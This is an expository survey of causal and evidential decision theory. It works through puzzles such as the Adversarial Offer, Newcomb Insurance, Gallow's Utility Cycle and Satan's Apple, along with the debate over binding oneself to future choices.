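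One reader of the post imagines an outside observer who opens one door, sees whether the person behind it is a decider, and then chooses the answer for the whole group. If she picks the door at random, what she sees is useful evidence about the coin, so she should choose yea if she finds a decider and nay if she doesn't, for an average payoff of 1/2 × $910 + 1/2 × $700 = $805. But if a host who knows the roles always shows her a decider, she learns nothing about the coin and should choose nay. The group is in this second position because everyone who gets to answer is a decider. As another reader points out, the deciders as a group learn nothing from hearing that they are deciders.

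The calculation also overcounts in the same way as the thirder's in Shaw's game. After tails, yea raises the donation by $300 only once, but nine deciders each count that $300. Only one decider counts the $600 that yea loses after heads. Another suggestion from the discussion is to split the donation equally among the deciders and let each pass on her share. For a decider, yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These amounts are in the same ratio as the original $550 and $700.

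The step that misleads her is comparing $910 with $700 as if her own answer decided which of them the charity gets. After tails, it takes nine answers to move from one to the other. CDT does not make this mistake. It holds the other deciders' answers fixed:

| What any other deciders say | Yea now | Nay now |
|---|---|---|
| All yea | $910 | 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $700 = $70 |
| All nay | 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $100 = $10 | $700 |

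A causal decision theorist who expects the others to say nay will therefore strongly prefer to say nay as well. Unfortunately, yea is also stable. If she is sure that the others would all give the same answer, she should say yea once she is about 45 per cent confident that their answer would be yea.

This makes the problem easier to get wrong than the High-Low game. A decider who compares the two stable policies using her updated credence will pick the wrong one, so she would go wrong if she applied Harsanyi and Selten's axiom after learning her role. She might also go wrong with team reasoning, but Gold and Sugden's version guards against this by using only what is common knowledge in the group, and nobody's role is common knowledge among the ten. If the group is all ten people, the answer to "What should we do?" is still nay.

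The post *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* describes a more extreme version with a million people and a coin that lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. After heads, everyone must choose between H and T, and the world ends unless they all choose H. After tails, one randomly selected person must choose, and the world ends unless that person chooses T. The world survives with probability 999/1000 if everyone's policy is T, but only 1/1000 if everyone's policy is H. Yet a person who has to choose should be about 99.9 per cent confident of heads, since she would almost certainly not have been selected after tails.

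If she assumes that everyone else will choose as she does, H seems the obvious choice. If she follows CDT and is certain that the others will choose T, she chooses T, because after heads the world is lost whatever she does. But she should choose H if she thinks there is more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that all the others will choose H, because heads is so much more likely than tails. Here CDT permits the good policy, but a slight doubt about the others would make her abandon it.

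Armstrong's (2011) decision theory for such cases includes assumptions about how other people's choices relate to one's own, which he calls "self-confirming linkings". He defends the theory as a practical way to achieve certain gains, and does not claim that it is the ideal theory of choice. A causal decision theorist can believe that the others will choose as she does, but she can't treat their choices as effects of her own.

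### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Ten people raising money for one charity have no conflict of interest, but two copies of a selfish person do, however alike they are. In an example from the discussion of Psy-Kosh's problem, Jimmy can either take one piece of chocolate for himself or have three pieces given to Jenny, and Jenny has the same choice with the roles reversed. They get three pieces each if both are generous and one each if both are selfish.

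In general, suppose that each of two twins can pay c to give the other b, where b is greater than c. The first twin's payoff is

| | Other twin gives | Other twin keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Give | b − c | −c |
| Keep | b | 0 |

If p is her probability that the other twin gives, then giving is worth pb − c and keeping is worth pb. Keeping is better by c whatever p is, so both twins keep their money and get 0, though each would have got b − c if both had given. With b = 2, c = 1 and an extra payment of 1 to each twin, this is the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) work through it for two identical deterministic agents and find that CDT values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1.

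p is the same in both lines even though the twins are so alike. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, explains this with a causal diagram in which arrows run from the twins' common background to each of their choices. To evaluate a choice, CDT deletes the arrow leading into it and treats the choice as set from outside, so the other twin's choice keeps its original probability.

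David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem. If b is $1,000,000, c is $1,000, and each twin starts with $1,000, then each twin's four possible payoffs are the same as those in Newcomb's table. Keeping the $1,000 corresponds to taking both boxes, and the other twin takes the place of the predictor.

The payoffs are additive, but Conitzer's guarantee doesn't cover the twins because they don't share a total payoff. A twin who gives loses c, and the benefit b goes to the other twin, whose payoff she doesn't count.

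Each gift adds b − c to the twins' combined payoff, whatever the other twin does. If both twins care about that total, CDT recommends giving, and neither needs any belief about the other. If a twin values the other's money at only a fraction f of her own, giving gains her fb − c, so CDT still recommends it whenever f is above c/b. For example, Jimmy should give the chocolate away if Jenny's enjoyment matters to him more than a third as much as his own.

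However, a shared payoff is not enough without additivity. Gold and Sugden consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players care about the average of their payoffs, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one defects. Mutual cooperation is now stable, but so is mutual defection, much as in the High-Low game.

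This doesn't happen in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Colman write that averaging has the same effect in the familiar version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the averages there are 3 if both players cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if both defect. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, as it is for twins who share the total of their gifts. Sharing the payoff removes the conflict of interest in both versions, but the players still have a coordination problem only in the first.

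Selfish twins can't appeal to a shared payoff, and causal decision theorists maintain that each does best to keep the money, because giving would leave her c poorer whatever the other twin has done. If keeping the money is a sign that the other twin has kept hers too, that is "simply bad news", as Gold and Colman put it. Critics answer that identical twins must make the same choice, so the only real possibilities are that both give or both keep. Soares and Fallenstein likewise object that CDT holds one twin's act constant while varying the other's, although it is logically impossible for the two acts to differ.

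The causalist's reply is more convincing here than it was for Beauty. Beauty compared only her own totals, whereas each twin would most like to keep her money while the other gives. Soares and Fallenstein themselves accept that someone who could rewrite one of the two agents after the copying, on that agent's behalf, should make it defect, and that someone who writes the program for both should make it cooperate. A causal decision theorist can also agree with the second claim, since writing the program causes both acts. Even a selfish agent who expects to be one of the copies would choose a program that gives, because she would then get b − c instead of 0. But once she is in her room with the choice still open, under CDT she should keep the money.

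## Sequences of choices that cost a causal decision theorist money

A causal decision theorist who acts alone and remembers everything may still be unable to control what he will choose tomorrow. Several philosophers have argued that CDT can then lead him to give money away.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist pays to take part although he could walk away without losing anything. Other people could profit from such a case, so they would have a reason to set it up. Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify, because a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and still leaves with more than he brought. He also wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play, because he expects the opaque box to be empty.

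### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so both boxes contain money if she expected him to buy nothing. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right. The buyer cares only about expected dollars and has no way of randomising that she can't foresee.

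Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that she expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Box 1 contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so it contains money with probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. By the causal formula, buying that box is worth at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Buying nothing is worth nothing, so he buys a box.

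Whichever box he buys, there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. With only a 25 per cent chance of finding $3 in a box that costs $1, he loses an average of $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). He agrees with this calculation once he has paid, because he can then treat his choice as evidence about the prediction. An agent following EDT would use the 25 per cent chance from the start and buy nothing.

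The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75 per cent of the time, as long as her accuracy is above 50 per cent. If her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55 per cent accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The buyer would then expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

A causalist who says that nobody could predict him would therefore have to be completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people follow exploitable patterns in rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020, one online bot had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. A deterministic program is in a worse position, because a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

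### Paying to avoid the offer

The one-shot offer costs the buyer money only on average, and causalists and evidentialists disagree about how to calculate that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday unless the buyer pays her $0.20 on Monday to cancel the offer. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay. He knows all the rules, and he can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

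If he refused both offers, he would lose nothing. But he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, though he may not know which one. CDT treats Tuesday's purchase as an event outside his present control, so he values it at −$0.25, as an outside observer would. Paying $0.20 is better than that, so he pays.

He would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. Paying is a sensible precaution given what he would do on Tuesday. Defenders of CDT therefore have to justify Tuesday's purchase or show that CDT doesn't require it.

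Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside. This is their reply to the objection that the seller knows more than the buyer, so this isn't a proper Dutch book.

Causalists can also point out that they already accept a similar change of mind in Newcomb's problem, where CDT favours committing to one box before the prediction is made and taking both afterwards. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent loses her influence over the prediction once it is made. In the two-day offer, the seller has made her prediction before either choice. The only relevant change between Monday and Tuesday is that the purchase becomes the buyer's present choice, and Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this inconsistency much harder to defend.

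### Choices that remain best once made

The buyer regrets his purchase at once, so perhaps CDT shouldn't recommend it. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still has the highest causal expected value when the agent knows he will make it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

In the Adversarial Offer, no option is ratifiable. If the buyer knows that he will buy box 1, he should expect to find the money in box 2. If he knows that he will buy nothing, he should expect both boxes to contain money, and buying either then looks worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. So if CDT requires ratifiability, it no longer recommends buying a box, but it doesn't recommend any other option either.

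The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this largely disposes of the problem. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer use the buyer's credences from before he deliberates, and he prefers a version of CDT in which an option must have the highest expected value at the time of choice. Under that version, the buyer can't rationally settle on any option and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

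Even indecision isn't stable if the seller can foresee it. Schwarz says that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, although he could understand someone who thought that rationality gives no guidance here. The intuition seems right, but it doesn't come from CDT. Buying nothing seems better because people who buy nothing lose nothing, while people who buy a box lose 25 cents on average, which is the comparison EDT makes.

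Tossing a coin to choose a box would help the buyer if the seller couldn't predict how it would land. He would gain $0.50 on average, and choosing at random would be his only ratifiable option. But plain CDT never requires him to toss the coin, because a random choice is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better box is worth. If the boxes seem equally good, he may be willing to toss the coin, but CDT also allows him to break the tie alphabetically.

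The seller can also take countermeasures. She may not know how the coin will land, but she can try to predict whether he will toss one and leave both boxes empty if she thinks so. Tossing it is then no longer ratifiable. This doesn't guarantee her a profit, since a buyer who thinks she expected a coin toss may simply leave. But if she can watch him choose, and removes the money when she sees a coin, tossing it would *cause* him to lose. CDT then tells him not to toss it, and he is back in the original problem. (An unpredictable coin wouldn't give causalists an advantage over evidentialists anyway, because EDT would also recommend tossing it.)

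Another reply is that the buyer need not have a single probability that each box is empty. He could consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by the distribution on which it does worst, both purchases have a negative value, so he buys nothing and has no reason to pay on Monday. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every distribution.

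This reply works no matter what the seller can foresee, and Oesterheld and Conitzer list it among the changes that could save CDT. But it requires the buyer to turn down two bets when he is sure that at least one would win. Some philosophers consider that irrational, although here it saves him money.

### A guaranteed $40

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer tries to show, without relying on intuitions about such offers, that the fault lies in CDT. In his example, an agent may take an envelope that contains $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, put the $100 in B if it expected her to take A, and in A if it expected her to take B. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

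The values the causal formula gives the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. If the Frustrater is almost perfect, an agent who follows CDT nearly always opens an empty box.

Before this, the agent chooses between Room 1, where she gets $35, and Room 2, where she faces the envelope and the boxes. If she knows that she follows CDT, she expects to get almost nothing in Room 2, so she enters Room 1.

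This violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle. The principle states that if an agent knows that one decision includes an option that would pay $40, and that every option in another decision would pay $35, then she strictly prefers to face the first decision if she is rational. The same holds for any other two amounts, as long as the first is larger. A perfectly rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own choices. The principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly, since they may have good reason to avoid temptation. If CDT were correct, someone who always followed it would be perfectly rational, yet she takes $35 to protect herself from what she would do in Room 2.

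Paying $0.20 on Monday is a sensible precaution, but the same reasoning makes it awkward to defend the payment that way, because a perfectly rational buyer shouldn't need the precaution.

The replies to the Adversarial Offer apply here too. A box chosen by an unpredictable coin is worth $50 on average, so an agent with such a coin can safely enter Room 2. An agent who judges each option by its worst distribution takes the envelope. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, adds that CDT recommends a box only to someone who is neutral about risk. A causalist could become risk-averse and take the $40, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and so dismiss the intuition that favours the envelope.

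However, risk aversion gives little protection against a good predictor. A seller who is right 99 per cent of the time could put $50 instead of $3 in the boxes of the Adversarial Offer. The buyer would believe he had at least an even chance of winning $49, against a possible loss of $1. Few people are cautious enough to refuse such a bet, but he would still lose 50 cents on average.

### Ahmed's principle for sequences

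The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem assumes that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows that an identifiable alternative would leave one better off. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports the principle that one shouldn't make a sequence of choices if one knows in advance that an identifiable alternative sequence would leave one better off. He then presents a case in which CDT violates the principle for sequences, and concludes that causalists have no good reason to accept the principle for single acts.

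Schwarz discusses the case, called Newcomb Insurance, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The agent faces Newcomb's two boxes, but the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that one. She is almost certain that the prediction was right. After choosing, but before looking inside, she has to bet on whether it was. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

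| Sequence | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever she does with the boxes, she will then bet that the prediction was right. She knows this when she chooses between the boxes, so she only needs to compare the sequences that include that bet. If she is confident that the predictor expected one box, she should take one and get $125 instead of $25. If she is confident that it expected both, she should take both and get $25 instead of losing $75.

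Whether she takes one box or both, betting "right" pays her exactly $50 less than another sequence would have. Taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", whatever the predictor expected. Taking both and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong".

Ahmed uses the case to argue that causalists are inconsistent, not that they end up poor. They criticise one-boxers for leaving $1,000 behind, yet here they leave $50 behind themselves. An agent who takes one box and bets "right", as an evidentialist would, will almost certainly get $125.

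Schwarz replies that the two principles have different support. An agent should do as well as she can in her present situation, which gives her a reason to reject an act if a better one is available now. It doesn't give her a reason to reject a sequence of acts, because she doesn't directly control her later acts and should treat them like another person's. Schwarz compares her to a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can't bring about mutual cooperation by herself.

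Schwarz admits it is still puzzling that, under CDT, it matters whether the agent makes the two choices together or one after the other. Her aims don't change between the boxes and the bet, and she learns nothing except what she chose. But if she made both choices at once, she couldn't stick with one box and a bet on "right", because she could always improve on it by switching both.

Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a version of the case in which the agent can toss a coin to choose between the boxes. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. The only plan that CDT then lets her settle on is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If she makes the choices separately, she can take one box, bet "right" and get $125. She would therefore do better to decline an offer of control over both choices at once.

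### When the loss is certain

Ahmed (2018) claims in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that some sequences of choices guarantee a loss under CDT. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, and so can't see, or may ignore, evidence that any observer could see.

Spencer constructs such a case by changing what the boxes contain. The transparent box contains $10. The opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a debt of $50 if it expected her to take both. The bets are the same as before.

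| Sequence | Opaque box contains $50 | Opaque box contains a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, and the agent initially thinks the money and the debt are equally likely. She knows she will bet "right". Taking one box is then worth 1/2 × $75 − 1/2 × $125 = −$25, and taking both is worth −$15. So she takes both and loses $15 for certain, when she could have gained $25 for certain by taking one box and betting "wrong".

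Although Spencer rejects CDT, he doesn't think this case refutes it. The agent's credences change when she takes the boxes, because her choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains. Taking both boxes is better by $10 according to her credences before she chooses, whichever way she bets later. Betting "right" is better by $30 according to her credences afterwards, whichever boxes she took. Her two choices therefore have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma between an earlier and a later self, and Spencer considers both choices rational.

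This excuse doesn't work for the agent with the two rooms. If she thinks boxes A and B are equally likely to contain the $100, she values every option in Room 2 at more than $35 before and after she goes in, so a conflict between her earlier and later selves can't explain why she stays out.

Ratifiability is more useful here than in the Adversarial Offer, since the agent now has two ratifiable choices. If she knows she will take one box, she expects it to contain $50, and taking one box and betting "right" is worth $55 on average. If she knows she will take both, she expects the debt and prefers to lose only $15. On Schwarz's version of CDT, she should choose the best ratifiable option, so she takes one box and avoids the certain loss. But "best" here means having the highest expected value *given that she chooses it*, which is EDT's measure. Not every causalist will want to use that measure,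 even to choose among options that already pass a causal test.

### Gallow's Utility Cycle

In Spencer's example, the agent loses money only if she starts with certain credences. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow presents a case in which an agent loses money whatever credences she starts with. She takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, whose contents depend on an earlier prediction. Some of the boxes may contain a bill that she has to pay.

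| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box she takes, there is an 80 per cent chance that the predictor expected her to take that box and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two. When all three boxes are available, which one CDT recommends depends on which one she thinks she will take.

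If someone removes C, it no longer does. B pays $100 more than A if the predictor expected A or B, and $200 less if it expected C. Since she can't take C, the chance that the predictor expected it is only 10 per cent. Taking B instead of A is therefore worth an extra

0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70

whatever she thinks she will do. In the same way, C is worth $70 more than B if those are the only two boxes, and A is worth $70 more than C.

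Now suppose she sends an assistant to fetch A. Before leaving, he removes C as an option and offers to bring B instead if she pays him $60. She expects to gain $10 by switching, so she pays. If she had asked for B, he would have offered C, and if she had asked for C, he would have offered A. Knowing all this in advance doesn't help her, because she will pay to switch whichever box she asks for first. The boxes are worth nothing on average, so if she plays repeatedly she loses $60 a round. She could have had the same box for free by asking for it at the start and then refusing to switch.

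She would even pay to change the order in which she considers the boxes. If she must first take or refuse A, she knows that if she refused it, she would then choose C over B. She prefers A to C, so she takes A. If she must first take or refuse B, she takes B for a similar reason. She values B at $70 more than A, so she would pay $60 to start with B.

### Is the smaller decision part of the larger one?

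These choices seem to violate the basic consistency principle that adding an irrelevant option shouldn't make an impermissible choice permissible. Gallow illustrates it with an old joke about a man who orders steak rather than chicken, then switches to chicken when he hears that there is also fish. CDT forbids A when only A and B are available, and it likewise forbids B and C when each is paired with the box that beats it. So if CDT permits any box when all three are available, it permits a box that it forbids in one of the pairs.

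Gallow replies that the choice between A and B is not a true part, or "subdecision", of the choice among all three. It would ordinarily count as one because A and B have the same payoffs on both menus, and because each option is equally strong evidence about the prediction on both menus. But he adds the condition that the extra options must not create a cycle of preferences with the original ones. C does create one, since the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C when she compares them in pairs. In his view, C is therefore a relevant option and gives her an additional reason to prefer A to B, because A is better than C and C is better than B.

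With this condition, the principle no longer applies to Gallow's case, and he shows that it never conflicts with CDT's advice about pairs in other cases. But the condition looks tailor-made, since it exempts only the menus that produce the conflict. He rejects the simpler alternative of saying that the decisions differ because the agent's probabilities of taking each box differ. His reason is that the principle would then hardly ever apply.

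Gallow concedes that the argument about subdecisions doesn't save the agent any money. He accepts the $60 loss and calls it an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Her earlier and later selves are like separate people who each act rationally but together ruin what they share. She could avoid the loss if she could bind her later self.

Schwarz agrees that a bad sequence doesn't show that any single choice in it was irrational, but he rejects the comparison with a tragedy of the commons. He argues that such a tragedy can't arise among people who care only about the total, and that both selves in Gallow's case care about the same total. This objection may fail, since Spencer's two selves also want the same total and still undermine each other because their credences differ. The same could be true in Gallow's case. An agent who gives each of the three predictions a probability of 1/3 sees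 no advantage in B over A, so she thinks paying $60 to switch would be a waste. After she has asked for A and C is gone, she is 90 per cent confident that the predictor expected A or B, and she thinks switching is worth the money.

Schwarz prefers to say that the set-up favours evidentialists, much as Newcomb's problem does. Suppose two players both ask for A, and the predictor is never wrong. The evidentialist will keep A, so the predictor has put nothing in it. The causalist will switch to B, so the predictor has put a $100 charge in A and nothing in B, and she is right that switching improves her position.

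This complaint is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where the causalist has less money available. In the Utility Cycle, every player starts with one empty box, one with $100 and one with a bill, and Schwarz concedes that causalists don't strictly have worse options at the first stage. Gallow stresses that someone who was indifferent between the boxes would earn more than a causalist in the same environment.

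### What is left for the causalist to say

The Utility Cycle is harder for causalists than the Adversarial Offer because most of the earlier replies don't work against it. Ratifiability doesn't help, since paying to switch is ratifiable and keeping the box is not. Judging each option by its worst distribution doesn't help either, because switching has the better worst case as long as the distributions are consistent with the predictor's stated reliability.

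Randomising helps only if the predictor can't foresee the result. In the comments on *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz told Gallow that all three predictions are equally likely in that case, so the agent should keep whichever box she picks at random. He agreed that she has to switch if the predictor can foresee the result, and he found that case "still worrying".

A causal decision theorist can still reply that a bad sequence doesn't show that any single choice in it is irrational. This is a reasonable answer to Newcomb Insurance and the Utility Cycle, at least for someone who accepts that an agent has to treat her later acts as given. It doesn't help with the Adversarial Offer, because a buyer who faces only Tuesday's choice still pays a dollar for a box that he will value at 75 cents as soon as he has bought it.

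Causalists can also point to sequences in which evidentialists do worse. Weatherson (2024) describes one in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* and says that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. In an example from Gallow, an evidentialist chooses between two boxes on behalf of an orphan, Oliver. The first box contains $100 if a predictor expected her to take it and nothing otherwise. The second always contains $10 more than the first. The predictor is 90 per cent reliable, so she values the first box at $90 and the second at $20.

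Oliver has looked inside and wants to tell her what he saw. If she listens, she will take the richer box, whatever he says. She would rather not know, and would let the organisers take $60 from Oliver to keep him quiet, since she expects the poorer box to leave him with $30 instead of $20. Gallow thinks a rational agent would not behave this way. But he warns causalists not to treat predictable losses in a sequence as a refutation of EDT, because by that standard the Utility Cycle would refute CDT as well.

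## Plans and commitments over time

The losses in the Adversarial Offer and the Utility Cycle depend on a predictor, but a causal decision theorist with a perfect memory can also ruin herself without one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) show this in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with a case that has infinitely many choices, and conclude that a rational agent may badly need a way to bind her later self.

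### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he gets through them all in two minutes. She has to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many slices, but not if she takes only finitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to have as much apple as possible.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to this case. The slices are a half of the apple, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Each slice gives Eve utility equal to its size, and leaving the Garden reduces her utility by 10. If she takes the first hundred slices and stops, she gets almost 1. If she takes every slice, she must leave and gets 1 − 10 = −9.

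Suppose Eve is sure that what she does with one slice won't affect what she does with the others. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave whether or not she takes this one. If she takes finitely many, adding this one keeps the total finite, so she can still stay. Taking slice n therefore gains her 1/2ⁿ in either case, and CDT requires her to take it. The same reasoning applies to every slice, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

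Conitzer's guarantee doesn't cover Eve, because her payoff isn't additive. It is the total size of the slices she takes, minus 10 if she takes infinitely many, and no single slice contributes any part of the 10. The payoff does meet Conitzer's second condition, since taking a given slice instead of refusing it always adds the same amount, whatever Eve does with the rest. But deriving his additive formula from this condition requires switching choices one at a time, and no finite number of switches leads from taking no slices to taking them all.

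In Three Awakenings, Beauty overlooked the step from one press of Right to two, where the loss occurred. Eve's problem has no such step, because she must leave the Garden only if she takes infinitely many slices, and no single slice makes the difference. If the limit were a million slices, she would keep count and stop before exceeding it. With infinitely many, she also has no last choice from which to reason backwards, so her perfect memory doesn't help.

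The trouble comes from deciding about the slices separately. Arntzenius and colleagues compare Eve's choice to choosing clothes for a party. If your green trousers improve every outfit and you have finitely many outfits, the best outfit includes the green trousers. But Eve has no best combination, because she can improve any finite selection by adding another slice. So if she could choose a whole combination at once, rationality wouldn't require her to include every slice. She could choose a large finite number of slices instead.

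### What binding would do for Eve

If Eve can irrevocably commit herself at the start to taking the first million slices and no more, she is in much the same position as if she were choosing them all at once. An ordinary resolution is not enough, because under CDT she should break it. After a million slices, the next one is still worth having and still makes no difference to whether she stays.

She might also be able to influence her later choices without binding them. If she is confident that taking the first slice would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, CDT recommends refusing. But as Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues, this influence would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If she refused the first slice but still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later one, she would be practically certain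 to take infinitely many.

"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" describes Eve, who is offered an apple cut into infinitely many slices and will be thrown out of Eden if she takes infinitely many of them. The paper accepts that if she can't bind herself to a plan, and her choice about one slice doesn't influence her other choices, she is rationally required to get herself thrown out. To make this easier to accept, it replaces her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one slice and care only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he serves her best by taking slice 37. The paper holds that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

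### A contract for Newcomb's problem

CDT recommends making a commitment when doing so causes a better expected outcome than not making it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives an example. Before the predictor fills Newcomb's boxes, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges her to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Once she has signed, taking both boxes gains her $1,000 but costs her $2,000, so CDT recommends taking one. In the paper's model, signing guarantees that the predictor will expect her to take one box. If she doesn't sign, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

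"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" compares three theories for agents who make several choices in a row. Action-evidential theory treats the agent's next act as evidence about hidden facts, such as what is in the box in Newcomb's problem. Policy-evidential theory treats her whole plan as evidence, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. Causal theory has only one version because it treats choices as interventions, which provide no evidence about hidden facts whether the agent intervenes on one act or a whole policy.

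| Plan | Value under either evidential theory | Value under the causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't sign, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal agent signs the contract and takes one box. Both evidential agents take one box without signing, since they don't need a contract to do so, and they finish $290,000 ahead of her on average.

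The causal figure of $501,000 assumes that an agent who doesn't sign thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. But if she knows that she follows CDT and will take both boxes, she should expect the predictor to foresee this, so not signing is worth only about $11,000 to her. At a price of $300,000, she signs on either calculation. At $600,000, signing is worth $400,000, so she declines on the first calculation and signs on the second. An agent that ignores what it knows about its own later choices may therefore turn down a commitment it would benefit from. The buyer who paid $0.20 to avoid the Adversarial Offer did take such knowledge into account.

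If someone offers the contract after the prediction, signing can no longer affect what is in the box, so the causal agent declines it and takes both boxes. The same limit applies if she tries to change her own character instead of signing a contract. dxu, a reader of Carlsmith's (2021) *Can you control the past?*, considers two followers of CDT who hear about Newcomb's problem and agree to become one-boxers. They would take one box if the predictor examined them after this conversation, but both if it had made its prediction earlier, even if it could have foreseen the conversation. In Meacham's version, the predictor decides before the agent is born, so no commitment she makes can affect the prediction.

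Causalists can accept all this, since they already distinguish cultivating a disposition from acting on it. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT, grants them the distinction. If a rich superintelligence gave millions to people who believed that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but the belief would still be false.

### Is the lack of binding an excuse?

Meacham attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues a view he calls the *Binding Principle*, that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Eve, for example, would be fine if she could bind herself, but she would then be in a different situation.

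He does accept the weaker excuse that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But that excuse doesn't help CDT with Satan's Apple, since other rules allow Eve to stop taking slices.

The problem can also arise in finite cases. Meacham discusses one from Reed Richter, although it does need a predictor. A man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death chose one of the two cities to wait in, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man would go. The man can reach either city in an hour. Nightfall is five hours away, and if he is still in the desert then, jackals will eat him, which would be worse than meeting Death. Whenever he makes some progress towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns round. He paces back and forth for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has just enough time to reach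 the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city at once and spend those hours in a tavern.

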